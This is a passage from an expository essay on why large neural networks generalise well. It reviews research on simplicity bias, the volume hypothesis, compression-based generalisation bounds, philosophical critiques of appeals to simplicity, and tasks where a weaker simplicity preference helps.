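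One experiment compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted them perfectly, then was tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training labels, and a learner choosing uniformly among them would do no better than guessing on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks with the smaller standard deviation predicted much better. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

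The network with the wide start still had a strong preference for simple functions. It gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. Suppose each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). Together they have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

If α is 1, the two effects cancel, and random weights are as likely to give a function of complexity 50 as one of complexity 100. If α is 0.8, a function of complexity 100 is 1,024 times as likely as one of complexity 50. With the narrow start, the two effects nearly cancelled.

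Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit above the complexity of the target made the learner with no preferences steadily worse, but it hardly affected the network with the narrow start. A strong enough preference for simple functions thus served the same purpose as restricting the model class.

All this could still be irrelevant if gradient descent ignored how common a function is among random weights. To check, the researchers treated those probabilities as a Bayesian prior, P(f). A function that gets a share ε of all inputs wrong fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so after training its probability should be roughly proportional to

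P(f) × (1 − ε)^m.

With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 16 of the 128 inputs would need a prior about 5,100 times the target's to be equally likely. A version of this formula that groups functions by complexity predicted the main trends in how complex the trained networks' functions were, for both starts, several targets and training sets of different sizes.

The evidence from images is weaker. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs predicted worse when they had more layers or more widely spread starting weights. Random networks with more widely spread weights also tended to compute functions with more decision boundaries between images, which the researchers took as a sign of complexity. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, the advantage of narrowly spread starting weights shrank, as it had for complex Boolean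 targets. But they could not calculate the Bayesian predictions for networks of this size. Widely spread starting weights can also make a network harder to train, so the preference for simple functions may not be the only cause of the difference in prediction.

Mingard and colleagues tried to explain why large networks predict well at all. In an article for the University of Oxford, Ard Louis, one of the researchers, says their findings are too broad to explain why one architecture beats another on particular data. He suggests looking for other biases, such as the assumption built into convolutional networks that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture.

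### Replacing gradient descent with random search

If the architecture is the main reason networks predict well, networks found without gradient descent should predict almost as well as those trained with it. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called Guess and Check, which drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 parameters and had to distinguish two classes of image, given between 2 and 32 training examples. Larger training sets were impractical because the odds of drawing a network that fits them all fall quickly with each added example. A random function fits 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4.3 billion tries, though a random network may have better odds on real images.

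The networks found by guessing had about the same test accuracy as those found by stochastic gradient descent. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict well take up much more space than those that predict badly. However, they compared only networks with a similar training loss, calculated after rescaling each layer. Without this restriction, gradient descent did much better. In tests with more examples, they used other methods that need no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. The results were again similar to those of gradient descent, but these methods search near the best solution so far, so they do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

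Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 make the network's outputs large, so the loss is tiny as soon as the classifications are correct, and training practically stops. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, gradient descent averaged 96.3%. The smaller weights made no difference to guessing, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change their classifications.

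Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guessing that already fitted the data perfectly, and it improved the predictions of nearly all of them. In this setting, then, the weights that predict best take up only a small part of the space. Making the networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but not of guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Extra depth made guessing worse and did not improve gradient descent, and they attribute this to the architecture.

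Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks found by guessing predicted better, but this result depended on how they rescaled the loss. When Peleg and Hein rescaled it by how steeply the output changes with the input, wider networks were less accurate at a given loss. Across all the networks found by guessing, without grouping by loss, width made almost no difference to accuracy.

Training sets of 16 images are too small to settle the question. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images and ten classes with an algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm walks randomly through the possible weights, favouring combinations of training and test accuracy that it has seldom visited. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination from how strongly the algorithm had to favour some combinations to visit all of them equally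 often. To make this feasible, they restricted each weight to +1 or −1. The table shows the results for their basic network. The third column gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images.

| Images | Training examples | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
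| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap also narrowed in most of their other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. They think this may explain why another team, which used larger training sets, found that typical solutions often predicted as well as carefully trained ones.

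The trend looks different when measured in errors. On the digits, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Architecture clearly accounts for much of the accuracy, since a typical solution classifies 75% of new digits correctly and guessing would get 10%. But with 600 examples, gradient descent still more than halves the errors on the digits. Nobody has made the comparison on networks as large as the ones people use.

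### A flexible class with a preference for compressible functions

Wilson attributes good prediction in general to a flexible model class combined with a mild preference for simple functions within it. In one test he fitted second-order, 15th-order and penalised 15th-order polynomials to data from three functions of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two for every function and every amount of data, because it used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. He argues that large networks behave similarly, and that the relevant kind of simplicity is low Kolmogorov complexity.

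Wilson relies partly on evidence from Goldblum and colleagues (2024). He reports their findings that neural networks tend to favour outputs of low Kolmogorov complexity, that larger language models do so more strongly, and that real-world data mostly have low complexity too. If networks favour simple outputs and the data are mostly simple, one architecture can succeed on many unrelated problems. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because they average over all possible problems, and nearly all of those are as irregular as random strings.

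Wilson also claims that this account has mathematical support. Choose a code for networks before looking at the data, and let C be the number of bits it uses for the trained network. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This formula does not include the size of the model class. One can train a network by any method, compress it, and calculate the bound from the size of the compressed file. The table gives the bound for 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence.

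| Size of compressed network | Percentage points added to training error |
|---|---|
| 1,400 bits | 9.9 |
| 10,000 bits | 26 |
| 100,000 bits | 83 |
| 32 million bits | 1,489 |

The last row describes a network with a million uncompressed 32-bit weights, for which the bound is meaningless. Compression can make the bound much tighter. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who guaranteed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For the formula above to give a guarantee that strong, a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 3,900 bits.

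PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, can save further bits because they apply to a probability distribution over networks, so there is no need to specify a single network when many would do equally well. Suppose one in 1,024 of the networks drawn from the prior fits the data. Choosing at random among those that fit takes only 10 bits, however many bits it would take to write out a single one. If good solutions take up a large volume, as the volume hypothesis proposes, these bounds become tighter.

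Unlike the VC dimension, such bounds distinguish networks that have learned from those that have memorised. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels with ten classes almost certainly cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the network and the images together determine all the labels. At that size, the bound adds 107 percentage points to the training error, so it correctly guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a precise sense in which enormous networks are simple, and Wilson replies that compressed size is one.

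He also cites Chiang and colleagues to argue that good prediction does not depend on the optimiser's biases. Peleg and Hein's results weaken that argument, but the bounds do not depend on it, because they hold for a compressible network no matter how it was found.

### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind leave a gap. As they describe it, researchers first find that training favours some of the functions that fit the training data perfectly, such as those with small norms, smooth curves or short descriptions. The researchers then call this a preference for simplicity, and finally assume that preferring simplicity is good for prediction.

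For the last step, classical theory has a theorem linking low capacity to a small generalisation gap. But capacity is a property of a class of functions, while the new accounts use properties of individual functions, for which Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem. They therefore think that calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like the application of a familiar principle.

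The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning method needs assumptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but point out that the classical guarantee holds for whichever class a researcher chooses, while the new explanation works only if one particular preference happens to suit the problem.

In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss compression bounds, which look like the theorem they say is missing. They accept that these bounds apply to individual models and can be informative, but reply that the bounds depend on a prior and are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under that prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify expecting short descriptions by citing the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is an assumption about the data and not a consequence of the theorem. Bounds based on weight norms or margins don't supply the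 missing theorem either. They use the trained network's norm to pick out a class and then rely on that class's capacity. They are also usually too loose to be informative for networks that fit their data perfectly.

The reply is right that the formula does not favour simplicity as such. As with Pearl's small classes, a code could assign its short descriptions to very complicated functions, and the guarantees would be just as good. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that Wilson's bound is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity.

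The reply seems too strong for a particular network, though. Anyone can check whether the network compresses well in a code chosen beforehand by looking at the size of the file, so this need not be assumed. If it does compress well and fits the data, the guarantee follows without assuming that the world is simple, beyond the usual assumption that old and new examples come from the same distribution. The formula does not explain why training on these data produced such a compressible network when training on random labels would not have. Explaining that difference requires some claim about the data.

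The bounds are also looser on noisy data, where the puzzle began. Suppose 10% of 50,000 labels with ten classes are wrong at random. A network that fits all of them needs about 39,000 bits to encode which labels are wrong and how. The formula then adds at least 52 percentage points to the training error. If such a network gets 80% of new cases right, its true error is far below that bound, and something else has to explain why fitting the noise did so little harm. Wilson shows that a related quantity gets steadily worse as more labels are altered, so this approach does predict the direction of the change.

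### A Popperian reading

Popper held that a simple hypothesis is easier to refute, not that it is more likely to be true. "The law is a straight line" conflicts with more possible observations than "the law is a parabola", since every straight line is a special case of a parabola with no curvature. Three points can refute the straight line, but it takes at least four to refute the parabola. A scientist who moves to the simplest surviving hypothesis will therefore discover mistakes sooner. An account like this would not need a theorem connecting simplicity with truth.

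Buchholz and Raidl take this approach when they compare implicit regularisation with Popper's advice. They prefer this comparison to earlier ones between Popper's simplicity and the VC dimension, partly because the VC dimension describes a class of hypotheses, while Popper was concerned with a single hypothesis. They also draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists give up a hypothesis only when they have a better one with more empirical content. Training likewise discards a function only by replacing it with another.

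Popper's example also compares classes. "The law is a straight line" is a single hypothesis, but it covers every possible straight line. A trained network gives one definite output for each input, so a single reliable observation could refute it, and the same is true of even the most irregular function that fits the data. Judged by how easily observations could refute them, all these functions are equally simple. Falsifiability therefore gives no reason to prefer the function with the smaller norm or the shorter description. The comparison describes how training proceeds, but it doesn't explain why the final function should do well on new data.

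### Simple worlds, simple data and suitable domains

In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, a preference for simple functions helped only when the target was simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to argue that real targets are simple, but endorse none of them.

The most ambitious answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2025) proposes a principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify it, but argues that inductive reasoning has to start from some principle of this kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe. They also warn against circular reasoning. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but anyone who uses it that way cannot then cite the world's simplicity to explain the success. Mingard and colleagues come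 close to inferring simplicity from success when they suggest that the success of networks in science reflects something deep about the structure of nature.

The claim also depends on the choice of language, because a world that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count that choice as part of the assumption. For networks, the architecture and the coding of the inputs serve as the language, as the unit with two inputs illustrates on a small scale.

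Perhaps people make the data simple. Scientists decide what to record, sort it into categories and put it into a standard format. People who assemble labelled photographs, for instance, may leave out any that are blurred, show several things at once or have disputed labels. The remaining photographs may follow simpler rules than everything a camera could record. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that nobody has to put in particular patterns by hand, since image classifiers receive only each pixel's colour values. The collection process only has to leave simple patterns for a network to find. They admit that the idea suits some data better than others. Developers collect text from the internet mostly as they find it, so any simple patterns in it must come largely from its writers or the world they wrote about.

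Another approach is to look at one domain at a time instead of seeking a general answer. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) argue that the puzzle arises because classical theory assumes nothing about the data. They point out that photographs of the real world follow "very specific, non-arbitrary probability distributions". The pixels are related in ways that comparing two at a time would miss. The photographs also show power-law scaling, which means that the strength of the variation changes by a constant factor each time the level of detail doubles. Batterman and Woodward think deep networks succeed on images because the networks are good at finding and using this kind of structure.

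This is the most testable of the three proposals, because researchers can measure the structure of a set of images and alter it to see whether networks predict less accurately. It explains less than a general principle would, though Batterman and Woodward leave open whether other kinds of data have similar scaling. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it something of a retreat, and they doubt whether Batterman and Woodward would describe what they found as simplicity. If networks predict well because they suit the statistics of photographs, the explanation may not need to mention simplicity.

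### Tasks that call for less simplicity

If the preference for simple functions is an assumption about the task, it should make predictions worse on tasks where the assumption is false. Damien Teney and colleagues have tested this by changing the architecture. In 2024, they found that a network with random weights usually computes a function of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. According to Chang and colleagues, this complexity depends especially strongly on the activation function and on the weights that some networks use to rescale activations between layers. ReLU networks favour simple functions, but other activation functions can weaken the preference.

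In a 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues let training choose the activation function as well, and found that different tasks benefit from simplicity preferences of different strengths. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Teney's team judged ReLU networks close to optimal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Teney's team wrote that, contrary to popular belief, the simplicity bias "is not universally useful".

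This seems to conflict with Goldblum and colleagues, who proved, according to Wilson, that even convolutional networks designed for images have a bias that suits tabular data. Both can be right, because Goldblum and colleagues need only show that such a network predicts better than its size would suggest, while Teney and colleagues ask whether another preference would predict better still.

A strong preference for simplicity can also lead a network to rely on shortcuts. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, "green background" may be a simpler rule than any description of a cow. This rule fits the training data and works on test photographs from the same source, but it fails on a cow on a beach. Chang and colleagues cite experiments on artificial data in which an excessive preference for simple functions made networks perform worse on unfamiliar data and easier to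 fool.

Their own results with CLIP models, which they trained further on particular tasks, are mixed. Models with a stronger preference for simplicity did better on photographs unlike the training data, the opposite of what one would expect from the shortcut argument. They also held up better against images altered to fool a different model, but not against images altered to fool the model itself, as in the earlier example.

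The best strength for the simplicity preference also varied with the architecture. By Chang and colleagues' ratio, in which a higher number means simpler, an unmodified transformer-based model scored 3.18 and an unmodified convolutional one scored 1.59. Consistent with this, the transformer generally performed best with less strengthening of the preference, and on some tasks it performed best when they weakened it.
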